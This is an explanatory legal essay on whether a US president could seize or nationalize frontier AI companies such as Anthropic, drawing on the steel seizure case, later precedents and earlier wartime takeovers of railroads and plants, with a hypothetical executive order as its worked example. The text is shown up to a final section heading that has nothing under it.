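# Can a President Take Control of AI Companies? The Legal Debate over Government Seizure of Frontier AI Firms

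## What taking control of an AI company could mean

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, through its Google DeepMind unit. All are private-sector companies whose managers decide which uses of their models to allow. That arrangement came into dispute in 2026, when the US military wanted fewer limits on its use of Anthropic's model, the White House considered taking shares in several companies, and writers on the left and right argued over whether the government should own the industry outright.

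The legal question is whether a US president could take control of an AI company, and on what authority. The answer depends largely on what "control" means, because an order to fill a government contract and an order to hand over the company rest on different laws. Timing also matters, because officials can carry out an unlawful order for days or weeks before a court stops them, and software can be copied within a few days.

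### What there is to control

A frontier AI company has five main kinds of assets, which sit in different places and often belong to different people.

The model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The files can reach terabytes, but copying them is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Officials could therefore obtain a model by copying its weights, without occupying the company's offices, and the company would still have its own copy. To take the model away from its developer, they would have to find and secure every copy.

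Computing power comes from data centers full of specialized chips, and AI companies rent much of it from cloud companies such as Amazon. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Cloud companies can also become involved in disputes about a model. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model before the government temporarily restricted access to it in June 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, which recounts the episode, suggests that control over the release of models may be split between AI companies, cloud providers and governments.

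Staff know how to train, repair and improve the models, and they can resign. The Cairo Review argues that in China, where the state has far more leverage over private firms, a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing.

Contracts tie the company to suppliers, customers and the government. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million, Fortune (2026) reported. A company can also prohibit certain uses of its AI in its contracts, so a fight over control can begin with a dispute about those terms.

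Shares normally carry both votes and a claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of its first sale of stock to the public, describes two kinds of shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. A trust holds one kind, a special class that generally gives it the power to elect a majority of the board. A company of the seven co-founders will hold the other, a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A government that bought every Class A share, the kind offered to the public, would still have less than half of the general vote and could not choose most of the directors.

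### Degrees of control

From the weakest to the strongest, the main forms of government control are these:

- Regulation: the government sets rules, and the company runs itself within them. In 2026 the Trump administration briefly cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos model, including that of some of its inventors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- Pressure through contracts: the government uses its weight as a customer. President Trump barred all federal agencies from contracting with Anthropic after the company refused to lift its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Reason (2026) reported in February.
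- Compelled production: the government orders a company to supply something, if necessary before it serves other customers. The first Trump administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to expand the output of medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- Ownership stake: the government acquires shares. It is now the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026).
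- Seizure: the government takes possession of a business and directs its operation, while the owners keep title. President Truman did this to most of the country's steel mills in 1952.
- Requisition: the government takes the title to, or the use of, particular assets in return for payment. In 1917 it requisitioned large steel ships that were under construction in American yards.
- Nationalization: a company or industry passes lastingly into public ownership, normally by statute. Britain's Parliament did this to the coal mines with an act of 1946.

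The ranking is rough. A 10 percent government stake can leave managers freer than a strict contract does, and requisitioning a critical data center might hurt a company more than briefly seizing its offices. The government can also use several forms of control at once.

Press coverage tends to label different kinds of government involvement a "takeover" or "nationalization". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) is about government ownership stakes, but according to its full headline, Republicans want to "nationalize" AI companies. Inside Telecom's *State, Pentagon Want to Seize Control of Frontier AI Labs* describes the blacklisting of Anthropic and a diplomatic campaign against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, neither of which is a seizure. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reported that David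 Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, warned against nationalization, although the proposals then under discussion were for equity stakes.

Writers who want public ownership mean different things by it. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for nationalizing companies that investors have turned away from. (Sanders is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator.) Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the companies taken for next to nothing, with their owners given "$20 and bus fare". He wrote the piece because readers had mistaken his earlier column for a bailout proposal. Bailouts and confiscations are easy to confuse because both can end in public ownership, but they differ in what the owners receive, which is a constitutional question in the United States.

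### Where a president's authority comes from

To use any of these forms of control, a president needs authority from a statute (a law passed by Congress) or from the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1952 when it held that President Truman's seizure of the steel mills was unlawful. Neither the importance of a problem nor a company's refusal to cooperate gives the president that authority.

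An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to officials of the executive branch. Officials can begin carrying it out the same day. But it gives the president no power over a private company beyond what a statute or the Constitution already provides. A later president can also revoke it with another order.

A statute can let a president compel AI companies to cooperate instead of asking them to. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 lets companies voluntarily give the government 30 days' access to a model before release and, according to The Cairo Review, rejects any licensing requirement.

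### How the question became live

On June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length memo that predicted a government-led AI project. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", which *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites among growing calls for government involvement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work.) By September 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) was working out what safeguards such a project would need. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable at cyberattacks that the company withheld it from general release. By early June President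 Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had all floated some form of public ownership stake (Fortune, 2026). The restriction on Fable 5 followed later that month. In August officials told AI executives that the government would review new models for dangerous uses. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026). As of December 2026 the leading companies remained in private hands.

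Much of the later debate borrows from Aschenbrenner's memo. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also argued that the alternatives were worse. He thought a private company probably could not protect its model weights against the full force of Chinese espionage. If superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, amounts to a weapon, he did not want a chief executive to have sole control of it. He also doubted that companies racing one another would slow down when safety tests gave unclear results.

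Aschenbrenner expected the project to be closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to literal nationalization, which he did not think was necessary. It might be a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, which the companies would join more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He wrote that Congress would probably have to take part, to supply the money and to act as a check. He left the details open, including what would happen if a company refused. The Anthropic dispute raised that question in 2026, over a contract, before any government AGI project existed.

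### How likely a full takeover looked in 2026

In April 2026, The Atlantic published *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* by Matteo Wong and Lila Shroff. According to a summary by the news site Claw Times, they spoke to about a dozen people, including legal scholars, AI policy specialists and former officials of the Pentagon and the Trump administration. The outcomes they described ranged from utility-style regulation to complete nationalization.

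At the mild end, the government would treat AI companies like electricity suppliers. It could cap prices at cost plus a margin, require reliable service and guarantee every customer a basic level of access. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, compared this with the treatment of internet, cable and telephone providers. A middle course, "soft nationalization", would combine equity stakes with board seats and exchanges of staff. The government already held 10 percent of Intel, and OpenAI had already put Paul Nakasone, a retired director of the National Security Agency, on its board. In a full nationalization, top researchers would work from the Pentagon's secure facilities for classified material, and the military would control the computing power.

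Wong and Shroff judged that last outcome "in all likelihood not going to happen". The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the industry is worth trillions of dollars. But they left room for an emergency. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told them that some kind of nationalization could become "potentially imperative" if AI displaced so many workers that a handful of companies ran most of the economy.

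Cost is a good argument against buying the whole industry. It is a weaker argument against taking one company for a few months, because the owners would keep their title and the government would pay far less. Claw Times lists President Wilson's takeover of the railroads in the First World War as a historical precedent for nationalization, but it was a seizure in the sense defined above, since the government ran the lines, paid the owners for their use and gave them back in 1920. Even if nationalization is unlikely, that is little reason to think seizure is unlikely too.

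The Cairo Review also expects government control to grow gradually. It forecasts mandatory reporting and testing first, then government conditions on the release of models, and then classified development work and priority access to chips and power. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if those measures failed or there was a crisis. According to the essay, a direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the Constitution that nobody could settle quickly. The essay uses "soft nationalization" more loosely than the Atlantic article does, counting even the 2023 reporting rules as a step in the process. By that definition, soft nationalization began years ago, although the companies' owners kept their shares and their right to run the business.

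### The test order

An invented case makes the legal questions easier to handle. Suppose that an American frontier AI company rents its data centers from a cloud company and sells the military a model with built-in restrictions on some uses. The military demands a version without them, and the company refuses. Congress has passed no law about the dispute. The president then signs an executive order, the test order, which instructs officials to:

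- (a) take possession of the company's offices, its model weights and its rented data centers;
- (b) keep its staff working under a federal manager; and
- (c) retrain the model without its restrictions.

Some of the facts come from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the order goes well beyond anything officials had done by December 2026. The existing owners would keep title, so the order is a seizure and not a nationalization. Part (c) adds a form of compelled production, because the government would use the company's people and tools to make a product the company has declined to make.

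Each part affects different people. Under part (a), the AI company owns the offices and weights, but the data centers belong to a cloud company that has not refused any request and may be serving other customers from the same buildings. Under part (b), a federal manager can give instructions, but an engineer may prefer to resign, and a law that lets the government hold a building does not necessarily let it stop an employee from leaving. Part (c) would change how the model responds to its users, which involves the constitutional protection of speech as well as the protection of property.

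The three parts would also take different amounts of time. Officials who controlled the premises and had the right passwords might copy the weights within hours or days, possibly before a judge had read the company's complaint. Retraining would take longer and require computing time and people who know the model, so a court would have a better chance of stopping it. If the court ruled against the president on every point, it could order officials to leave the offices and return the data centers, but it would have more trouble making sure they kept no copy of the weights.

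## The steel seizure case and presidential power without a statute

The test order cites no statute, so the president's lawyers would have to find authority for it in the Constitution. President Truman's lawyers tried this after he seized most of the country's steel mills, and they lost 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), still the leading Supreme Court case on what a president can do at home without Congress. But each of the six justices in the majority wrote an opinion, and they disagreed about how much power a president has in a real emergency. A president defending the test order would try to use that disagreement.

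### The strike and the seizure

In late 1951, while the United States was fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union could not agree on a new contract, and the union gave notice that it would strike when the old one ran out on December 31. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union put off its strike while the board worked. In March 1952 the board recommended a settlement. The union accepted it but the companies refused, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

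A few hours before that deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which told the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer made the companies' own presidents operating managers for the United States. Existing management stayed in place except where he directed otherwise. He could also set the terms of employment, and he was to return the mills once the government no longer needed to hold them. Truman only wanted the mills to keep making steel. The test order is harsher because it puts a federal manager over the AI company's staff and has them build a product that the owners have refused to make.

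Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. Twelve days later he wrote again and said that Congress could reject the seizure. Congress neither approved nor stopped it. The companies obeyed under protest and sued Sawyer, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government on June 2.

The government conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. Two statutes allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, but Truman had not met those conditions, and his lawyers dismissed the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In the trial court, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge rested the case on the president's inherent powers, meaning those a president holds under the Constitution without any grant from Congress. The government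 drew these powers from three clauses of Article II, which vest "the executive Power" in the president, make the president commander in chief, and require the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Its lawyers argued that together these clauses let a president act to avert a national catastrophe.

### Black's rule and Jackson's three categories

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, said that a president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and he did not think the three constitutional clauses the government cited were enough. He reasoned that deciding to take over businesses to prevent strikes is making policy, which is the work of lawmakers. A president executes the laws by carrying out a policy Congress has chosen, in the way Congress has prescribed, but Truman had chosen both the policy and the method himself.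 The government pointed to earlier presidents who had seized businesses without authority from Congress. Black answered that, even if they had, Congress had not lost its lawmaking power. In his view, an emergency did not give the president that power either, because the Constitution gives it to Congress "in both good and bad times".

Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, and later courts have leaned on it heavily. He had been President Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general, and he thought a president's powers rise and fall with the position Congress has taken. He sorted cases into three categories, which he admitted were somewhat oversimplified:

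- With Congress: the president acts under an express or implied authorization. Presidential power is then at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the action carries a heavy burden.
- In Congress's silence: Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the president and Congress may share authority and the outcome may depend more on events than on abstract theory.
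- Against Congress's will: the president does something incompatible with what Congress has said or implied. A court can uphold the action only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone, so that Congress could not have limited it.

For the test order, the two approaches differ most when Congress has been silent. Black would find that the president had no authority, while Jackson would have to look further. The other justices were also divided on whether a president can ever seize a business without a statute.

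| Justice | Answer in 1952 |
|---|---|
| Black, Douglas | No. Douglas added that Congress could ratify a seizure afterwards. |
| Jackson | Possibly, where Congress has been silent |
| Frankfurter | Left open, including for a short seizure that would end unless Congress approved it |
| Burton | Left open for an imminent invasion or threatened attack |
| Clark | Yes, in a grave emergency, unless Congress has laid down a procedure for it |
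| Vinson, Reed, Minton | Yes, to protect programs that Congress has enacted until Congress can act |

Fisher, in the reference entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, also counts only Black and Douglas as insisting on specific authority for a seizure. Four justices accepted some emergency power without a statute, though one of them, Tom Clark, still voted against Truman. Treating Black's opinion as the whole of the law is therefore risky, even though four other justices joined it. The six justices in the majority agreed on a narrower point, that Truman could not seize the mills after Congress had decided to handle such disputes in other ways.

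### Why Congress's refusal in 1947 mattered

After the telephone and coal strikes of 1946, Congress considered giving the president a general power to seize plants when a shutdown endangered the public. The House voted the idea down by more than three to one. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 instead let the president appoint a board of inquiry and ask a court to halt a strike for up to 80 days. If the dispute was still unsettled, the president had to report to Congress, which could then pass a law for that particular emergency.

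Justice Felix Frankfurter gave the rejected amendment great weight, although a rejected amendment is not a law and legislators vote against proposals for many reasons. The record clearly showed that both supporters and opponents of the bill had understood that if mediation failed, only Congress could prevent a shutdown in a basic industry. He thought Congress had withheld the power "as though it had said so in so many words". Congress had also shown that it could grant presidents a seizure power explicitly when it wanted to. Frankfurter counted at least 16 such grants since 1916, all with limits on the power's duration or on the circumstances of its use.

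The refusal moved the case out of Jackson's twilight zone. It was also decisive for Clark, who thought a president has broad emergency power but must follow a procedure when Congress has provided one.

Under the facts of the test order, Congress has passed no law about the dispute and, unlike in 1947, has not rejected a proposal to authorize seizure. The AI company would therefore have to rely on more general laws about how the government obtains what it needs for defense.

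### The dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought the majority had given too little weight to the war. American forces had been fighting in Korea for almost two years, with more than 108,000 casualties. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for defense and military aid since the fighting began, and the weapons it was paying for required steel. The secretary of defense had sworn that a stoppage would immediately cut the production of weapons and ammunition, and the companies did not contradict him. Truman could have averted the strike by granting the steel companies a large price increase, but his officials believed that this would wreck the anti-inflation program, which Congress had also enacted. In Vinson's view, Truman was executing the laws by keeping the defense and anti-inflation programs going until Congress could decide what to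 do.

On Taft-Hartley, Vinson answered that the 80-day procedure was optional and that Congress had since allowed a separate route for defense disputes, which Truman had used. He added that the strike had already been delayed by 99 days and that no statute prohibited seizure. He also quoted Jackson, who as attorney general in 1941 had defended Roosevelt's seizure of a California aircraft plant during a labor dispute. Jackson replied that the two cases were quite different, and that a judge need not treat an advocate's statements as authority, "even if the advocate was himself".

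The dissent is strongest on the facts, since Truman was open with Congress and the shortage would have been real. Its legal theory is harder to limit, because the government has so many programs that a president can nearly always describe a seizure as carrying out one of them. If that were enough, the limits Congress has written into its seizure statutes would do very little to constrain a president.

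The dissent would also give the test order only limited support. Vinson stressed that the country's entire basic steel production was about to stop, and he said the Court did not have to consider the seizure of "even a single industrial plant", though he cited single-plant seizures as precedents. The test order takes over one company, and the military could try to buy from its competitors. Truman also promised to abide by whatever Congress decided, and the test order contains no such promise.

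### The argument for an inherent power over AI companies

Without a statute, a president could defend the test order roughly as follows:

1. Leaving the model under the company's control is a grave threat to national security.
2. Congress cannot pass a law in time.
3. The commander in chief must be able to secure what the armed forces need.
4. Therefore the president may take control of the company without waiting for Congress.

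Much of the public debate concerns the gravity of the threat. The Cairo Review asks when officials would conclude that a leading lab can no longer be left in private hands. They might reasonably reach that conclusion and still lack the power to act on it. In *Youngstown* the majority did not deny the emergency. Justice William O. Douglas said there could be "no doubt" that it bore heavily on the country, but he held that an emergency only gives occasion to use power that already exists. For Clark and the dissenters the gravity of the situation did matter, so a president would want to make the facts look as serious as possible. The facts behind the test order are not especially good for this purpose, because the military already has a working model and wants one with fewer restrictions. That is a real disagreement about national security, but it is less serious than running out of ammunition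 in a war.

The majority conceded much of the point about speed. Douglas accepted that Congress is slow and that the delay might cost lives. He and Frankfurter both quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who had written that the framers separated powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". Frankfurter added that a shutdown in a basic industry comes with plenty of warning. Jackson pointed out that Congress can grant emergency powers in advance. The attorney general had counted 99 such grants in 1939. Jackson also thought that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and he cited Weimar Germany, where governments suspended individual rights more than 250 times in 13 years.

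The dispute behind the test order grew out of negotiations over a product, and the retraining would take still more time, so Congress could vote before the retraining was finished. Presidents sometimes complain that Congress is too slow when the actual obstacle is that Congress would reject the proposal.

Black accepted that military commanders have broad powers in a theater of war, but he would not extend the president's power as commander in chief to taking private property at home to keep production going. Jackson argued that the Constitution gives Congress the power "to raise and support Armies", which makes supplying the forces mainly its responsibility. Even in wartime, the Third Amendment allows soldiers to be housed in private homes only as the law prescribes. Jackson concluded that the president is not also "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".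 He was particularly worried by the suggestion that Truman, by sending troops to Korea on his own authority, had gained the power to seize the mills that supplied them. On that reasoning, a president could increase his power at home by starting a conflict abroad.

AI makes this line a little harder to draw. A president could argue that a model built into military planning is part of the arsenal, and that commanders must be free to decide how to use it. That would be a fair argument about a model the government already possesses and has the right to use. But the test order makes a company's engineers produce a different model, which is procurement and falls on Congress's side of Jackson's line.

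Even if the president is right on all three points, the conclusion still depends on assuming that a president who needs a power must have it. Frankfurter rejected that assumption, writing that a president's lack of authority to deal with a crisis does not mean the government lacks it, because Congress may have the power but not have used it.

### The best replies for the president

A president's lawyers could begin by arguing that *Youngstown* was about a labor dispute and that an attack is different. Justice Harold Burton distinguished the strike from "an imminent invasion or threatened attack", and Clark's emergency power would be strongest in those situations. Vinson cited an 1872 case about army officers who had taken three river steamers during the Civil War. In that case, the Court said that officers may take private property in extreme necessity, in wartime or under immediate public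 danger, and that the government must pay for it.

An AI emergency might qualify if foreign agents were copying the company's weights, or if the model were being used in a cyberattack on the power grid and the company would not shut it off. Officials could enter a data center, disconnect the machines, tell Congress that night and leave a few days later. Four of the nine justices in 1952 would probably have accepted something like that in the absence of a relevant statute, and others had left the question open. But this argument justifies only what the danger requires. It might support a brief version of part (a) of the test order, the taking of the weights and data centers. It would not justify keeping the staff at work under a federal manager, as in part (b), or the retraining in part (c), which is not a response to a sudden attack.

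Another reply comes from the Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), probably the president's most useful precedent. During the Iranian hostage crisis, President Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American company, sued Iran's atomic energy organization for about $3.4 million it said it was owed for work on a planned nuclear plant, and a court attached Iranian property to secure the claim. To free the hostages, the United States then agreed to move such claims to an international tribunal. Carter canceled the attachments, and President Reagan suspended the lawsuits.

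The justices held that a statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, authorized Carter to cancel the attachments. They found no statute that specifically authorized Reagan to suspend the lawsuits, but they upheld the suspension anyway. Congress had passed related laws that gave presidents wide discretion in foreign crises. Presidents had also long settled their citizens' claims against foreign governments, including at least ten settlements since 1952, and Congress had created a commission to distribute the proceeds. The justices inferred from this history that Congress had consented. Lawyers use the term acquiescence when Congress knows about a long-standing presidential practice and does not object, which gives the practice some legal support. The justices also treated Jackson's categories as points on a spectrum and wrote that Congress's failure to grant a specific power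 does not necessarily imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security.

Congress's acquiescence in a past practice helps a president whose order falls in the twilight zone, but such a practice is hard to find for seizures. When Frankfurter reviewed the earlier seizures in 1952, he found only three comparable to Truman's, all between June and December 1941, and thought them far too few to establish one. Recent government shareholdings do not establish one either. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* points out that Truman seized the mills against their owners' wishes, while the Trump administration had so far acquired its stakes with the companies' consent. Congress could tolerate many voluntary deals without accepting a presidential power to take a company by force.

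In *Dames & Moore* (1981), the justices stressed that their decision was narrow, and they relied partly on the fact that the claimants could seek their money in another forum. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down tariffs imposed under the same emergency statute, a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court also called the 1981 decision very narrow and gave it no weight on the question of tariffs.

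The third reply is that courts have long deferred to presidents more in foreign affairs than at home. In 1981 the justices quoted a 1936 opinion that called the president "the sole organ of the federal government" in international relations. Jackson himself would have allowed the "widest latitude" when a president commands force against the outside world. A president could argue that frontier AI is mainly a contest with China, and that an order securing an American model is therefore foreign policy.

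But almost any important industry can be described this way, including steel in 1952. The test order applies to an American company, the data centers it rents and its employees. An order that kept a foreign government from obtaining the weights would be closer to foreign affairs than an order to retrain the model for the Pentagon.

The tariff case suggests that the current Court would not accept the foreign-affairs label without question. The government conceded in that case that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear words from Congress before reading a statute to grant vast power. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and that it still applied despite the link between tariffs and foreign affairs. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.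 The case was also about the meaning of a statute, so it does not settle how much inherent power a president has over property in an emergency. But six justices did rule against a president who had declared an emergency and invoked foreign threats.

### What the unitary executive theory adds

The unitary executive theory holds that, because the Constitution vests the executive power in one person, the president must be able to control the officials who exercise it. Supporters of the theory won a major victory on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a cause, although a statute protected commissioners from such dismissals. The Court ruled for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed the protection. *A President Unbound*, a critical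 article in the California Law Review, says the Court embraced a theory it had rejected in an earlier case, *Morrison v. Olson*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says the ruling probably applies to other commissions that issue binding rules, decide claims and bring cases in federal court.

This could help a president put pressure on an AI company. If a commission with authority over the company refused to open an investigation, the president could replace its members. The president could also immediately fire an official who refused to carry out the test order.

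But the theory concerns who controls the executive branch, and the test order raises the question of what that branch may do to people outside it. The opinion in *Slaughter*, as reprinted in Congressional Digest's *Opinion of the Court in Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), quotes an older decision that gave the president control of "those executing the laws". An AI company's engineers and chief executive do not execute the laws, and the president cannot fire them. Part (b) of the test order would put a federal manager in charge. The president could certainly control that manager, but this does not give the manager a right to enter the company's building.

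In the steel case, Sawyer was a cabinet secretary who did exactly what Truman told him to do. The seizure still failed because Truman had no authority to seize the mills and so could not give Sawyer any.

Some lawyers make a larger claim, that the words "the executive Power" grant the president broad powers that the Constitution does not list. The government argued this in 1952, when its brief called the clause "a grant of all the executive powers of which the Government is capable". Jackson wondered why, in that case, the framers also listed specific powers, some of them trivial. A president who relied on *Slaughter* to take over an AI company would need this larger claim, which does not follow from the power to fire any commissioner.

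### Where the test order falls

Assume first that Congress has neither granted nor refused a power to seize AI companies, and has set up no other procedure that covers the dispute. The test order would then fall in Jackson's twilight zone. Black and Douglas would still reject it. Under Jackson's approach, the order as written would probably fail too, because most of the circumstances weigh against the president. There is no sudden attack and no long practice of similar seizures, and the property is in the United States. Frankfurter left open the possibility of a short seizure that would lapse unless Congress approved it, but this order has no end date and does not ask for approval. A president who removed parts (b) and (c), limited part (a) to a few days and could show that a theft of the weights was under way would have a much better case.

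The order would fall in Jackson's lowest category if Congress had chosen other means of getting the military what it needs, and the president passed over them because they were slow or might not produce the model he wanted. He would then be in much the same position as Truman, whose lawyers had also complained about a cumbersome procedure. The Defense Production Act is the obvious candidate for such means. Lawfare describes it as giving the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defense, and notes that Congress has extended it many times.

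The president could argue, as Vinson did, that a law providing one method does not forbid all others, and could cite *Dames & Moore* for the point that Congress cannot foresee every crisis. No statute from the 1950s mentions model weights. But Jackson did not require a law about the exact dispute. He counted general statutes on military supply and government purchases of property against Truman because they showed that Congress had already addressed the seizure of private property. By that reasoning, the existing defense laws probably move the test order toward the lowest category, even though Congress wrote them with factories in mind.

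If Congress debated and rejected a bill to allow the seizure of AI companies, the president would have to argue that he alone has the power to control them and that Congress may not interfere. Even the dissenters in 1952 did not go that far. They defended the steel seizure partly because Congress could end it at any time, as Truman had told Congress.

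## Earlier government takeovers of private companies

Truman seized the steel mills without statutory authority, but most earlier American takeovers rested on a statute, and writers on AI now cite them as precedents. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (2026), a summary of a newsletter article, goes back to an 1862 law that let the president seize railroads and telegraph lines when public safety required it. Such histories often include cases of a different type, such as the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG, in which the government took shares in exchange for a loan. The closest parallels to the test order are cases in which officials took charge of a working business.

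### The railroads, telegraphs and telephones, 1917–1920

In August 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Congress included a clause in the Army appropriations act that let the president take possession of any transportation system in time of war and use it for troops, war material and other needs of the emergency. The country declared war on Germany in April 1917. By December, loaded freight cars were stuck for miles behind the Atlantic ports, and the competing railroads had failed to clear the congestion themselves. President Wilson took over the country's main railroads on December 28.

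Wilson put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge as director general. At first the companies' presidents kept running their lines under McAdoo's orders. In May 1918 McAdoo relieved them of that job and appointed federal managers. Most were experienced railroad men, often from the same line, but they now answered to the government instead of the shareholders. Part (b) of the test order, which puts a federal manager over the AI company's staff, resembles this later arrangement.

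The 1916 clause contained no formula for paying the owners. In March 1918, almost three months after the takeover, Congress set each company's yearly rent at its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The same act required federal control to end within 21 months after the ratification of a peace treaty. McAdoo later asked for five more years, and the railroad unions campaigned for the government to buy the lines outright. Congress agreed to neither, and the owners got their railroads back on March 1, 1920. The government had lost more than $1 billion, partly because it had raised wages and owed the rent whatever the lines earned.

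A joint resolution of Congress in July 1918 let the president take over telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems during World War I. President Woodrow Wilson used this power within a week, and on August 1 control of the telegraph and telephone companies passed to the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who had long wanted the government to own them. Burleson mostly worked through the existing managers. An owner who thought the government's payment was too low could take 75 percent of it and sue for more. The Bell companies, which dominated the telephone business, instead negotiated a contract under which the government covered their interest and dividends. Congress repealed the power the next summer, and government control ended on July 31, 1919.

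Two lawsuits from that year matter for later presidents. South Dakota challenged Burleson's increase in telephone rates, arguing that the war had not required him to take over the phones. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had given the president the power and that judges could not review whether he had used it wisely. In the other case, cable companies complained that Wilson had seized their undersea lines only days before the armistice. A federal judge in New York dismissed the complaint on similar grounds. The government returned the cables before the Supreme Court could decide the appeal, so the justices found the case moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to resolve.

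### North American Aviation, 1941

On June 5, 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, workers struck at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California, which built military aircraft. President Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over the plant on June 9. About 2,500 soldiers cleared the picket lines, and an Army officer took charge while the company's managers kept production going and the company continued to fill its government contracts. The Army left on July 2, after the dispute had moved toward a settlement that raised wages.

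Roosevelt's order cited his powers under the Constitution and laws in general, without naming a particular statute. That makes the case the most useful of the American precedents for a president with no statute. It is the aircraft-plant seizure that the steel dissenters cited against Justice Jackson, who set out the differences in a footnote to his steel opinion:

- North American had binding contracts to supply the government, and a 1940 statute already allowed the seizure of plants that refused government orders.
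- The owners had all but consented, because they admitted that they had lost control of the situation.
- The strike broke the union's own agreement, and national labor leaders approved of the seizure.
- The plant held machinery and materials that belonged to the government, and pickets were keeping workers away from them.

The AI company in the test order also has a contract with the military, so Jackson's first point slightly supports the president's case. But the contract is for a model with restrictions, and the company has not failed to deliver it. Its owners have refused what the military wants, whereas North American's owners welcomed the Army's help.

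### The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943

Roosevelt seized more plants and mines after Pearl Harbor, still without a statute written for the purpose. Coal strikes in the spring of 1943 persuaded Congress to pass one, which was also meant to restrain the unions. Roosevelt vetoed it, but Congress overrode the veto on June 25.

The War Labor Disputes Act let the president take possession of any plant, mine or facility equipped to make or mine articles useful to the war effort. He first had to investigate, then proclaim that a strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted work there, that the interruption would unduly delay the war effort and that a seizure was necessary. Wages and working conditions stayed the same unless the War Labor Board approved a change. Anyone who encouraged a strike at a seized plant could go to prison for up to a year. The government had to return the plant within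 60 days after the plant regained its earlier efficiency.

The act also barred new seizures once the president proclaimed the end of hostilities, and it let officials run what they already held for only six more months. Truman could still use it to take over the soft-coal mines in May 1946, well after the fighting had stopped, because he had not yet issued that proclamation. He issued it on December 31, 1946, and the mines returned to their owners at the end of June 1947. Congress chose to handle later strikes with court orders instead of seizure, so a president who wanted to take over an AI company today could not use the 1943 act.

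### Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945

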